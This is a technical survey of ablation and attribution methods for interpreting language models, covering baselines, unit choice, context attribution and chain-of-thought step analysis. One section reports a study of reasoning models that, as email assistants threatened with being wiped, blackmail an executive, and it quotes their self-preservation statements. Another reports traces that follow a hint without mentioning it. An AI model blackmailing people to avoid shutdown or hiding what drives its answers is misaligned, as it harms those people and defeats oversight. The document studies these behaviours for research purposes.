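| Method | Replacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | the part's normal activity may be far from zero |
| Mean ablation | the part's average activity over a set of inputs | the result depends on the set of inputs |
| Resampling | the part's activity on a randomly drawn input | it can bring in information from that input |
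| Matched input | the part's activity on a slightly altered prompt | it tests only the difference between the two prompts |
| Noise | the original activity plus random noise | some of the original information may survive |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that does the least damage | it requires a separate search for each part |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed replacing a unit's activity with the constant that harms performance least, in order to separate two kinds of damage. Any replacement deletes information about the prompt, and the experimenter wants to study the effect of that deletion. A replacement can also insert false information, so that later parts of the model respond as if to another prompt or receive a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. Zeros, averages, random activity and the best constant all delete the same information,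 so any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from false information.

Li and Janson compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to a person the model must name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 18% as much as using random activity and 33% as much as using averages. About nine tenths of the damage from zeros was therefore not caused by losing the component's information.

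The choice of method also affected the ranking of components. The ranking from matched inputs had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zeros, 0.83 with the one from averages and 0.91 with the one from the best constant. Changing the method can therefore change which head appears to matter most, even when the units stay the same. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a model down to the components a task needs, and had to keep more of the model to maintain good performance when it replaced the discarded components with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) started with zeros and then repeated its main experiments with averages, a check that other studies could copy.

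Matched inputs suit narrower questions. To find the parts of a model that track whether a subject is singular, an experimenter can swap in activity from "The keys" while the model reads "The key". Mueller and colleagues say this identifies parts specific to the contrast but misses others that the task needs. Replacing activity with an average identifies more parts, including irrelevant ones. For example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely after "dog", even though the neuron has no general role in grammar.

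The size of the unit also matters. If an experimenter replaces one head's activity with its activity on another prompt, the rest of the model still carries information from the original prompt, which may conflict with the replacement. Replacing the entire residual stream at one depth, at every position, removes the conflict. But the model then produces the output it would have given for the other prompt, so the experimenter can't tell which part was responsible.

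### Do the strong interactions fall inside units or between them?

Scores are easiest to interpret when units don't interact, which is a good reason to keep phrases such as "made it worth it" together. That example comes from *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a tool that lets users choose their own text segments.

An analyst rarely knows the interactions in advance, but can make reasonable guesses from grammar and known correlations and test them with a few joint removals. Checking every pair soon takes a lot of computation, since a text of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs. Grouping interacting parts into one unit also hides their interaction. For example, an editor who treats two sentences that give the same date as one unit won't learn that one of them is unnecessary.

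Whether units interact also depends on how the study measures the outcome. Delaunay considers two cues that support the same answer. Removing one lowers the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability p only from 0.989 to 0.943. Suppose removing the second cue lowers the log-odds by another 1.7, which brings the probability down to 0.75. The two effects add exactly in log-odds, but removing both cues lowers the probability by 0.24, while removing either one alone lowers it by only about 0.05. An analyst who measures probability would see strong redundancy and might merge the cues, but would have no reason to do so when measuring log-odds.

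Neither log-odds nor probability is always the better scale. In Delaunay's tests with planted rules, log-odds were more reliable when probabilities were close to 1 at revealing words that could each trigger an answer alone. They were worse at revealing words that worked only together, and they gave no consistent benefit on ordinary text.

### How many removals are affordable, and how noisy is each?

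Delaunay used up to 512 combinations of words per input, enough to test every subset of nine words. Longer inputs required sampling. On one set of prompts, running 512 combinations took 13 to 54 seconds on the five faster models and 290 seconds on a slower one. These models returned identical numbers when Delaunay repeated a request, so one run per combination was enough.

Generated answers can vary from run to run. Boyle and colleagues request ten responses for each removal and count how many satisfy a rule, such as containing the word "no". If the true rate is one half, the difference in proportions between two such sets has a standard error of about 0.22, so a leave-one-out test could easily show a change of 20 percentage points for a unit that has no effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 200 responses with the unit and 200 without it. *CafGa* fits its scores to many random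 removals at once, which averages out some of the noise. Finer units usually make the problem worse because there are more to test and each tends to have a smaller effect.

Inside a model, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the unit. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 37,000 MLP neurons. Testing all pairs of neurons would take about 680 million runs for each prompt. Mueller and colleagues describe faster approximations that use gradients to estimate the effect of every unit from a few passes through the model, but these are not always accurate.

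### Units inside a model

Mueller and colleagues call these units *mediators* because they lie on the causal path from a model's input to its output. Their survey covers layers, heads and neurons, as well as directions and subspaces. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as a learned feature, and a subspace spans several directions.

| Unit | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | there are few, so even slow methods are affordable | a layer does many things, so the result explains little |
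| Attention head | heads are few and capture relations between tokens | a head may have several roles, and others may compensate for its loss |
| Neuron | it is fine-grained and easy to list | it often responds to unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | it can capture a concept spread over several neurons | there are too many possible sets to test |
| Subspace | it can capture a variable spread over many neurons | finding one usually takes a hypothesis, labelled data or heavy computation |
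| Direction | it often corresponds to one concept | there are infinitely many, and finding useful ones takes extra training or manual work |
| Non-linear unit | it can capture more complex patterns | few methods exist for finding one |

Days of the week are an example of a pattern that one direction can't capture, because some models arrange them in a circle.

The best unit depends on the goal. Layers, heads or neurons may be enough to find roughly where something happens. To explain a behaviour without a prior theory, Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with fine units such as learned features, if there is enough computing power. To test a specific theory, they suggest looking for a subspace that plays the role the theory predicts.

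That last approach can only find what the researcher thought to look for. Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello first looked for a record of which pieces were black and which were white. Researchers later found that the model instead tracked "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", labels that swap with every turn.

### The case for fine units and the case for coarse ones

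Fine units can separate facts that a sentence combines. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini correctly advised against a restaurant that served only steak tartare, for a customer who wouldn't eat raw meat. Sentence scores identified the right two sentences but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the *only* dish. The user split the sentences into phrases, including "signature and only dish", and these received high scores. A measure of how well the scores predicted the effect of adding or removing text rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This is one example, and the user chose the phrases already knowing what correct reasoning would look like.

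Fine units also prevent opposite effects from cancelling out. A paragraph can score zero as a whole when one of its sentences makes an answer more likely and another makes it less likely. An analyst who starts with fine units can still merge them later.

Coarse units take less computation to test, keep phrases and duplicates together, and leave text that reads more naturally when they are removed. They may also be closer to how a model stores information. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of what single neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to. They found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour in the way the descriptions implied, and questioned whether neurons were the right unit.

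However, larger units can look better just because they contain more. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to match each description to the activity of one or more neurons. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the match improved from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with the 16 whose descriptions were most similar. With randomly chosen neurons, it rose from 0.29 to 0.69, so the advantage of choosing the right neurons shrank from 0.31 with one neuron to 0.04 with 16.

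Analysts often compromise by starting with coarse units and then refining them, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise. Boyle and colleagues warn that splitting only the highest-scoring unit can miss important parts of the others. For example, a paragraph containing two sentences whose effects cancel out would score zero and not be split, even if each sentence had a larger effect than anything in the paragraph that the analyst did split. Splitting a few randomly chosen low-scoring units would give the analyst some chance of finding such sentences.

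## Attributing to parts of the input: tokens, sentences, passages and table columns

Regrouping the values in one column of a table can change which column appears to matter most, even when the model stays the same. Hwang, Bell and colleagues demonstrated this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), with a model that predicts from survey data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They explained its predictions with SHAP, a widely used program that estimates Shapley values for a model's inputs. For one person, age ranked first, with a weight of 0.99. They then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width, replaced each age with the median age in its range, and ran SHAP again on the same model. Age fell to fifth place, with a weight of 0.37. The paper's main text gives the first weight as −0.59, so the fall in rank is more certain than the size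 of the drop.

The change kept age as one column but altered which ages counted as the same. In the paper's invented example, a lender has four applicants aged 30, 40, 50 and 40, and sorts them into "below 50" and "50 and above". Suppose the model's score rises by one point per year of age, regardless of anything else. Ann, who is 30, is ten years below the average, so her age contributes −10 to her score. If everyone below 50 counts as 40, the average becomes 42.5 and Ann's age contributes only −2.5, because she is now treated as the same age as two of the other three applicants.

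Merging two sentences left the value function v unchanged, but here the model receives 40 instead of 30 for Ann, so v changes and SHAP explains the model's output for a slightly different person. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured *fidelity*, the share of people for whom the new weights still add up to the original decision. When they searched for the age ranges that best hid the importance of age, fidelity was between 89% and 97%, depending on the task and the number of ranges. In the worst case, about one explanation in nine contradicted the decision it was meant to explain. The other explanations would pass that check, which is a problem for an auditor who receives only data the company has prepared.

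Hwang and colleagues also trained new models on the grouped ages, and in some cases age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. These larger shifts could come from the effect of grouping on the attribution or from the new models relying less on age, since age ranges give them less information. The data have only eight features, but a shift of 20 places is possible because the ranking lists a feature's categories as separate columns.

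Splitting a feature into columns creates redundant units. If one column records that a patient smokes and another that the patient doesn't, either column is enough to determine whether the patient smokes. An explanation may assign high importance to both columns or to only one. Hwang and colleagues computed a sum-of-members score for race by adding up the weights of all the columns that encode it.

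Merging racial categories had a stronger effect than grouping ages. In a model that predicts who has public health insurance, combining White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White was a strong signal by itself and that the merger diluted it. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether they retrained the model for this test. A retrained model could not distinguish White from Black people, so a low score for race might be accurate. If they used the original model, the low score would be misleading, because the model could still distinguish the two groups.

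### Pieces of words, words and sentences

For text, the smallest change of unit is from words to the pieces a tokenizer cuts them into. Delaunay scored 100 short inputs both ways, using a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Delaunay then deleted the highest-scoring units, from the top 1% up to the top half, and measured the average drop in the probability of the original answer. For all four scoring methods, switching units changed this average by at most 0.02 on any task, so both units identified influential text about equally well. The top-ranked words may still have differed, since different rankings can do equally well on this test.

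The method of removal mattered more. In one task, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the words with the highest log-odds Shapley values lowered the probability of the answer by 0.664, while replacing them with a mask symbol lowered it by 0.598. For randomly chosen words, deletion lowered it by 0.195 and masking by 0.297. The gap between top-ranked and random words therefore shrank from 0.47 with deletion to 0.30 with masking. This is probably because the mask symbol disturbs the model wherever it appears, which makes unimportant words look more important than they are.

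Whether words or sentences work better can depend on the scoring method. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim in a long conversation back to the earlier turns it came from. Most of the methods it tests use a model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These methods score either words or sentences, and each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring unit. The paper compares the two units on Llama-3.1-8B, using 62 claims from one set of conversations, ConFETTI, and 60 from another, TauBench. It measures success by F1, which combines the share of predicted links between turns that are correct with the share of correct links that the method finds.

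| Method | What it uses | Better unit | Advantage in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | the average over all heads and layers | sentence | 0.16 on ConFETTI, 0.13 on TauBench |
| AT2 | a weighting of heads learned from ablations | sentence on ConFETTI, mixed on TauBench | 0.11 on ConFETTI |
| AttnTrace | attention over random parts of the context | word | 0.07 on TauBench |

Attention often concentrates on punctuation and common words. If the units are words and each turn's score is that of its highest-scoring unit, a single comma can determine which turn the method selects. Under average attention, a sentence's score is the total for all its tokens, so one spike has less influence, but long sentences gain an advantage. AttnTrace runs the model on 30 random selections of the context, and Tang and colleagues think smaller units give it finer control over what each run includes. Using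 words as units raised the share of original sources it found on TauBench by 28 percentage points, but the extra computation made words impractical for long conversations.

The comparison used one model and about 60 claims per set. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample and settled the hardest disagreements. The results therefore measure agreement with those answers, which may differ from what influenced the model.

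### When the input repeats itself

Delaunay measured how much redundancy harms leave-one-out scores, using routine clinical notes and an instruction to classify a note as an emergency if it contained either of two code words. Each note contained both, so the code words were redundant. When leave-one-out scores were used to pick the top two words in each note, 64% of the picks were code words, compared with 98% for a Shapley estimate based on many combinations of words. When the instruction required both code words, making them synergistic, both methods scored 97%.

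The same thing happened in a more natural note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. The model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care, and deleting any single word changed this by less than 0.01. Leave-one-out therefore ranked "glasses" and "insistence" among the top five words but left out four of the five symptom words, even though these were good evidence that he needed immediate care. Deleting the one sentence that contained all the stroke symptoms would have removed them together.

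Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE for contexts that repeat instructions or facts. It measures how much a unit tells us about the model's output Y when we already know the rest of the context. For unit i, this quantity is the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where C with the subscript −i stands for all the other units. RISE divides it by the total over all units, so that the scores add up to one. The formula is an information-theoretic relative of leave-one-out and has the same weakness: two exact copies both score zero.

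Sengupta and colleagues prove this result, but it conflicts with the example they use to introduce the method. Person A tells someone to turn left to reach a café, person B repeats the advice, and person C gives different directions. The person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want an explanation to credit A and give B and C nothing, but the formula treats A and B alike, so A gets nothing either. They also state that adding a redundant unit leaves every original score unchanged. That can't be true in general, because adding a copy of A reduces A's score to zero.

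Treating the copies as one unit removes the problem. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(Y; A, B \mid \text{rest}) = I(Y; A \mid \text{rest}) + I(Y; B \mid A, \text{rest})$$

The last term is zero because B repeats A, so the pair receives exactly what A would receive if B were absent.

The experiments, which mainly used GPT-2 and questions about short passages, don't show a consistent advantage for RISE. In 30 examples with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out got identical results on both measures. A separate test with 20 examples measured how far each method split credit among duplicates. Attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and a removal-based method 0.73, where lower is better.

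One of the paper's examples shows a practical problem with removal. The units included the user's question as well as the retrieved text, and removal gave the question 92% of the credit. The model is unlikely to produce the answer without the question, whatever evidence it is given. An analyst who wants to compare pieces of evidence should keep the question in every run and score only the evidence.

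### Removing one passage or all of them

Many AI systems answer questions from passages they fetch and cite, but a model may instead answer from memory and cite a passage that happens to agree. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this happens. They took a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it now gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original. On this test, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model.

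The test changes every occurrence of the value together, so the model can't find the original answer elsewhere in the passages. An earlier version changed each passage's text but not its title. If a passage was titled "2016 Summer Olympics" and the year in its text was changed to 2029, the model could still read 2016 in the title, and the test would wrongly count the answer as coming from memory. Including titles in the unit roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

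Abbas and colleagues then asked whether removing passages could identify the claims that came from memory. Removal should lower a claim's probability less if the claim came from memory. They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the score correctly ranks a randomly chosen memory-based claim against a randomly chosen passage-based one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

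Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. Removing the whole context gave 0.619 to 0.751. These ranges differ in the score used as well as the unit removed, because the second comes from ConSens, which compares *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model, with and without the context. The paper also reports a simpler comparison of the claim's likelihood with and without the context, which is closer to changing only the unit.

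| Model | Memory-based claims | Largest drop from one passage | Single-passage drops added up | Likelihood with and without all passages | ConSens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 0.640 | 0.637 | 0.725 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 0.541 | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 0.656 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.739 |
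| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 0.616 | 0.611 | 0.643 | 0.665 |

The fourth column gives a sum-of-members score for the passages, and the fifth gives a group-as-one score. The group-as-one score did better on all six models, averaging 0.67 against 0.62. Abbas and colleagues explain that single removals do worse because of redundancy, since the model can get the same value from another passage or from memory. However, the gain from removing all the passages together is modest, and some of the differences are tiny. There are also few memory-based claims, especially for the smallest model.

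The unit of output made a larger difference than the unit of input. A sentence has about a dozen tokens, and usually only one of them contains the disputed value. When Abbas and colleagues measured the change in log-probability at that token instead of over the whole sentence, the average AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.77. This requires knowing which token to examine. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score of a similar measure fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when it covered every number in the answer.

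Even removing all the passages only tests whether the model could have produced the claim without them, which is slightly different from what Abbas and colleagues wanted to find out. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 claims, but for 191 of them it followed the passage when the passage gave a false value. Being able to produce a claim without the passages is therefore weak evidence that the model answered from memory when it had them.

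### Removing random subsets

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used on the Antarctica text, removes random sets of sentences. In the version that Tang and colleagues used, each sentence stays in the context with a probability of one half, and the method records the log-odds of the model's answer in each of 64 runs. It then looks for a baseline b and one weight w per sentence that minimise

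$$\sum_j \left(y_j - b - \sum_i w_i x_{ij}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here y is the log-odds in run j, and x is 1 if sentence i was present in that run and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. When an answer depends on only a few sentences, the method can therefore find them in fewer runs than there are sentences.

Without the penalty, and with enough runs, each weight would equal the sentence's Banzhaf value, so we can calculate how the method handles repeated evidence. Suppose a fact raises the log-odds by 5. If two sentences state it, each gets a weight of 2.5. If five sentences state it, each one changes the log-odds only when the other four are absent, which happens in one run out of 16, so each gets a weight of about 0.31. The penalty could easily reduce such small weights to zero. Random removal therefore helps when a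 fact is repeated once or twice, but it can still miss a fact that the context repeats many times.

The number of units also matters. The typical ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences, so 64 runs give fewer measurements than there are weights to estimate. Tang and colleagues think this is why ContextCite did poorly at finding the original sources of a claim. On Qwen2.5-7B it found about 41% of them, compared with about 55% for AttnTrace and 59% for a method that only compares the meaning of texts. If the units were six passages, 64 runs would cover every possible subset.

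More removals don't always help. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 removals per claim, its AUROC was 0.507, which is indistinguishable from chance and slightly below the 0.541 for removing one passage at a time. However, ContextCite is designed to measure how much each source contributes to an answer, and a source can contribute even when the model could have given the same answer without it.

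LIME, an older method, also fits a linear model to random removals, but gives more weight to runs that are more similar to the original input. For images, its units are usually patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, which a separate segmentation program draws beforehand. LIME can only highlight whole patches, so if one patch contains a bird's wing and part of the sky, the explanation must highlight both or neither. On a scanned document, patches based on colour may cut through a line of text or join a heading to the blank space around it. Changing the segmentation program can therefore move the highlighted area even if the classifier stays the same, so the analysis is worth repeating with patches drawn another way.

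### Evidence that later turns repeat

In a conversation, one turn can be redundant because it restates another. Tang and colleagues give the example of an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The assistant had earlier worked out from the customer's health reason and a booking record that the customer was eligible. An attention-based method, applied to the promise in a single pass, gave the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation. That message doesn't mention whether the insurance applies.

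Tokengeist instead applies the scoring method repeatedly, finding the turns that a claim drew on, then the turns that those drew on, until it reaches messages from the user or the system's instructions. With average attention, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94% across four models and both sets of conversations.

Distance alone doesn't explain why a single pass misses so many sources. Among ConFETTI sources at most four turns before the claim, a single pass found 65% of those the claim used directly, but only 30% of those two or three steps removed. Repeated tracing found about 90% of each.

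The problem also affects removal-based methods. If an experimenter deletes the booking record from the transcript, the model can still repeat the promise from the assistant's later statement about eligibility. On Qwen2.5-7B and ConFETTI, applying ContextCite repeatedly raised the share of sources it found from about 41% to about 85%. The same problem arises within a single answer when a model writes out its reasoning, because each sentence becomes part of the input for the next.

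## Attributing an answer to steps of a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out their working, called a *chain of thought* or a trace, before they answer. This text is a special case for attribution because a model that continues writing after a step is deleted may write that step again, whereas a sentence deleted from a passage stays deleted.

Here is an invented trace about the floor area of a room:

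> (1) The room is 12 metres by 15, so the area is 12 × 15. (2) That gives 180. (3) Wait, let me check that. (4) 10 × 15 is 150 and 2 × 15 is 30, which makes 180. (5) So the answer is 180.

Assume the model can answer correctly only if the number 180 appears in its reasoning. If an experimenter interrupts the model and forces it to answer, it fails after sentence 1 and succeeds after sentence 2, so sentence 2 gets all the credit. If the experimenter deletes sentence 2 from the finished trace, the answer doesn't change, because sentences 4 and 5 also contain 180. The answer also stays the same if the experimenter cuts the trace before sentence 2 and lets the model continue, because the model multiplies 12 by 15 again. This kind of resampling might give sentence 1 a high score instead, because without it the model could have added up the sides of the room.

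### Forcing an answer or resampling the rest

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used both forced answers and resampling on real traces. They chose sentences as units because sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. Sentences also often match the steps a language model finds when it divides up a trace.

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, working on ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. There were 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each problem, and they averaged 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences into eight categories, including planning, recalling facts, calculating, and expressing uncertainty (which includes backtracking).

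For the forced-answer scores, Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the trace at each sentence, added the opening words of a final answer, and collected 100 answers. They scored each sentence by the difference between the answers collected just before it and just after it, and calculations scored highest.

For the resampling scores, the model wrote 100 continuations without the sentence and 100 with it, each running to a final answer. The score of sentence i is

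$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\right]$$

Here A is the final answer when the model continues after the sentence S, A′ is the final answer when it continues from just before S, and T is the sentence it writes in place of S. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution of answers is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

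The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. If 50% of the answers are right without a sentence and 80% are right with it, and all wrong answers count as one outcome, the divergence is about 0.22.

The condition T ≉ S discards continuations that begin with a sentence similar to the original, since they don't show what happens without it. A separate model turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two sentences count as different if the similarity of their embeddings is below the median in the data.

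With resampling, planning and uncertainty scored highest, and calculations scored lower. Both methods used the sentence as the unit and differed only in how they removed it. A forced answer depends heavily on whether the model has already written the calculation. With resampling, the model can still do the calculation later, and usually will if an earlier plan calls for it. Someone shortening finished traces would therefore care more about the forced-answer scores, while someone steering the model towards a better method would care more about the resampling scores.

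Another way of removing the same sentences gave a third ranking. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence while keeping the later text as written, then measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. These changes had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the corresponding resampling scores, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is noise, and some is expected because blocking attention aims to measure direct effects, while resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences.

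These findings all come from 20 traces from one model. The scores for predictable sentences may also be less reliable than a sample of 100 continuations would suggest, because if 90 of them begin with much the same sentence, the score depends on the other ten.

### One occurrence or every occurrence

The filter in the formula checks only the sentence that immediately replaces the original. If the model returns to the same idea three sentences later, the original can still look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the unit from one occurrence of a sentence to every later occurrence of its content.

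Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. According to the emails, Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe the assistant at 5 pm and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence.

To remove a sentence's content, they cut the trace at that sentence, let the model continue, and searched the new text for the closest match. If the match was similar enough, they cut the trace at the match and repeated the process. The number of rounds the content survives is its *resilience*. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

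Importance was roughly uniform across sentence categories when the unit was a single occurrence. When the unit was all later occurrences, planning stood out, and self-preservation had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the blackmail rate were near 50%, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points in that rate.

The high score for planning may result partly from removing every occurrence of a plan, which comes close to removing the decision itself. For example, one planning sentence proposes emailing Kyle with a threat to expose his affair. A run in which nothing similar reappears is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed.

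The low score for self-preservation has a different weakness. "Must prevent wipe at all costs" expresses much the same motive as "My primary goal is survival". If their embeddings are too far apart for them to count as the same content, removing one sentence leaves the other in place, and each can look unimportant because the other still supplies the motive. The model also reads about the wipe in the emails and is instructed to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The motive could therefore influence the model even if no sentence in the trace stated it.

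Macar and colleagues also tried inserting self-preservation sentences, which barely changed the blackmail rate. Inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern, sampled from the model itself, reduced blackmail by up to 100% in some cases, so the test could detect large effects. But adding a motive that is already present might change little even if the motive matters. The researchers don't consider their result definitive. Stronger tests would block every self-preservation sentence at once or remove the threat of a wipe from the emails.

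The similarity threshold determines how large these units are. A lower threshold counts more sentences as the same content and so removes more text, while a higher one leaves paraphrases in place. Macar and colleagues set it at the median similarity and report no results for other values. The median depends on the sentences in the data and need not match what a reader would call the same idea. Repeating the analysis with a higher and a lower threshold would show whether the ranking of categories depends on this choice.

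Embeddings also ignore context, which matters for a sentence like "Let me check that." In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a reasoning step could be removed. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model processed each step without the preceding text.

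Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how hard it is to group sentences by meaning. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, then used embeddings to sort the sentences in its reasoning about each résumé into 32 clusters. For one résumé, a cluster with the example "Looking at the skills listed" lowered the rate of interview offers by 1.9 percentage points, while another with the example "Looking at his skills listed" raised it by 3.7. The difference may be noise, but if it is real, merging these clusters, which look identical to a reader, would hide opposite effects.

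Some influences are spread over so many sentences that no single sentence stands out. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of each trace into a prompt without the hint, adding one more sentence each time. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually. An analyst who scored single sentences could easily miss this influence, but removing the first half of the trace as one unit would show a clear effect.

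### Deleting steps one at a time and together

Experimenters can also delete steps from a finished trace and have the model answer without further reasoning. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with four reasoning models and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. They called a step critical if deleting it alone turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Only 125 of 3,042 steps were critical on GSM8K, and 80 of 8,507 on MATH-500. For every model and problem set, more than 90% of steps could be deleted individually without making a correct answer wrong.

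It does not follow that 90% of the steps can be removed together. In the room example, the model can lose any one sentence, but it fails if sentences 2, 4 and 5, which are redundant with one another, are all removed. The inference could go badly wrong in Zhai and colleagues' results for QwQ-32B on MATH-500, where only 3 of 2,604 steps were critical. If the other 2,601 could all be removed at once, nearly every trace would be empty, and the model would be answering without any reasoning.

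Zhai and colleagues also tested deleting several steps at once. In one test, they looked for the shortest opening of a trace after which the model could give the right answer, and deleted everything after it. On average, they could delete between 61% and 93% of the steps, depending on the model and problem set. For a problem about the domain of log x², the first of 86 steps was enough, and the rest derived the same result again or questioned it. A problem about converting a number to another base needed all 45 steps.

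These percentages overstate how much the reasoning could shrink in practice, because Zhai and colleagues chose each cut knowing the correct answer. When they instead stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number, they cut 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

The shortest opening tested was one step, so the test can't distinguish a useful first step from a problem the model could solve with no written reasoning. Results from a different reader suggest that this distinction matters. When Qwen3-30B-Thinking answered from its own traces on MATH-500, 91% of the steps could be removed, compared with 31% when GPT-4o-mini answered from the same traces.

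In another test, Zhai and colleagues kept only the first, last, middle or randomly chosen steps. With QwQ-32B's traces, keeping the last 5% of steps always gave the right answer, while reaching 75–85% accuracy with the first steps required keeping at least half of the trace. The result for the last steps is unsurprising, since the answer usually appears at the end of a trace.

Nikankin and colleagues designed a joint deletion test that avoids several of these difficulties. They kept only problems that the model usually got wrong without reasoning, which excluded 17–28% of the MATH-500 problems for which it had finished a trace. They then deleted any step that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it, and found the shortest opening of the remaining trace that still led to the correct answer. From that opening they removed steps one at a time, without restoring any. They accepted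 a removal only if at least four of five forced answers were still correct and the model still assigned the remaining text a reasonably high probability.

Their best method kept an average of 18–31% of the steps in the opening, depending on the model and problem set. The opening was 34–64% of the trace. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 7–19% of a trace was enough, so most steps could be removed together, at least on the problems that passed these filters. This figure comes from testing the remaining steps together, and no one could have predicted it from deleting steps one at a time.

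The procedure may not find the smallest set, or the only one. In the room example, removing sentences from first to last leaves sentence 5, while removing them from last to first leaves sentence 2. Removing steps in random order left 22–33% of the opening, close to the best method's result. But sets of similar size can contain different steps, so an analyst should compare several orders before calling the remaining steps *the* important ones.

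Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete an earlier step and measure how probable each later step remains, keeping the later text fixed instead of regenerating it. This takes one pass through the model per deleted unit, whereas generating 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences would take 14,400 runs. The method measures what supports the existing text, so it cannot show whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route.

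Wei and colleagues also tried adding deletions of two units at a time. They judged each method by how much the probability of later text fell when they removed its top-ranked units together. On GSM8K, the extra deletions improved this measure by less than 1%. That is weak evidence against redundancy, because the method sampled only about 100 of the 4,950 pairs in a 100-unit trace and fitted an additive model, which has no term for interactions.

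### Where one step ends and the next begins

These studies all report results for "steps" or "sentences", but they divide traces differently.

| Study | Where it cuts the text | How it merges pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | between sentences | no merging |
| Nikankin and colleagues | after sentences and at blank lines | no merging |
| Zhai and colleagues | at blank lines and before sentences that start with words such as "So" or "Wait" | adds pieces under 12 words to the previous piece |
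| Wei and colleagues | at blank lines | combines neighbours until at most 100 remain |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 32 steps per MATH-500 trace in Zhai and colleagues' study and 87 in Nikankin and colleagues'. The two studies selected traces differently, but much of the gap probably comes from their different rules for dividing traces into steps. A percentage of steps from one study is therefore not comparable with a percentage from the other.

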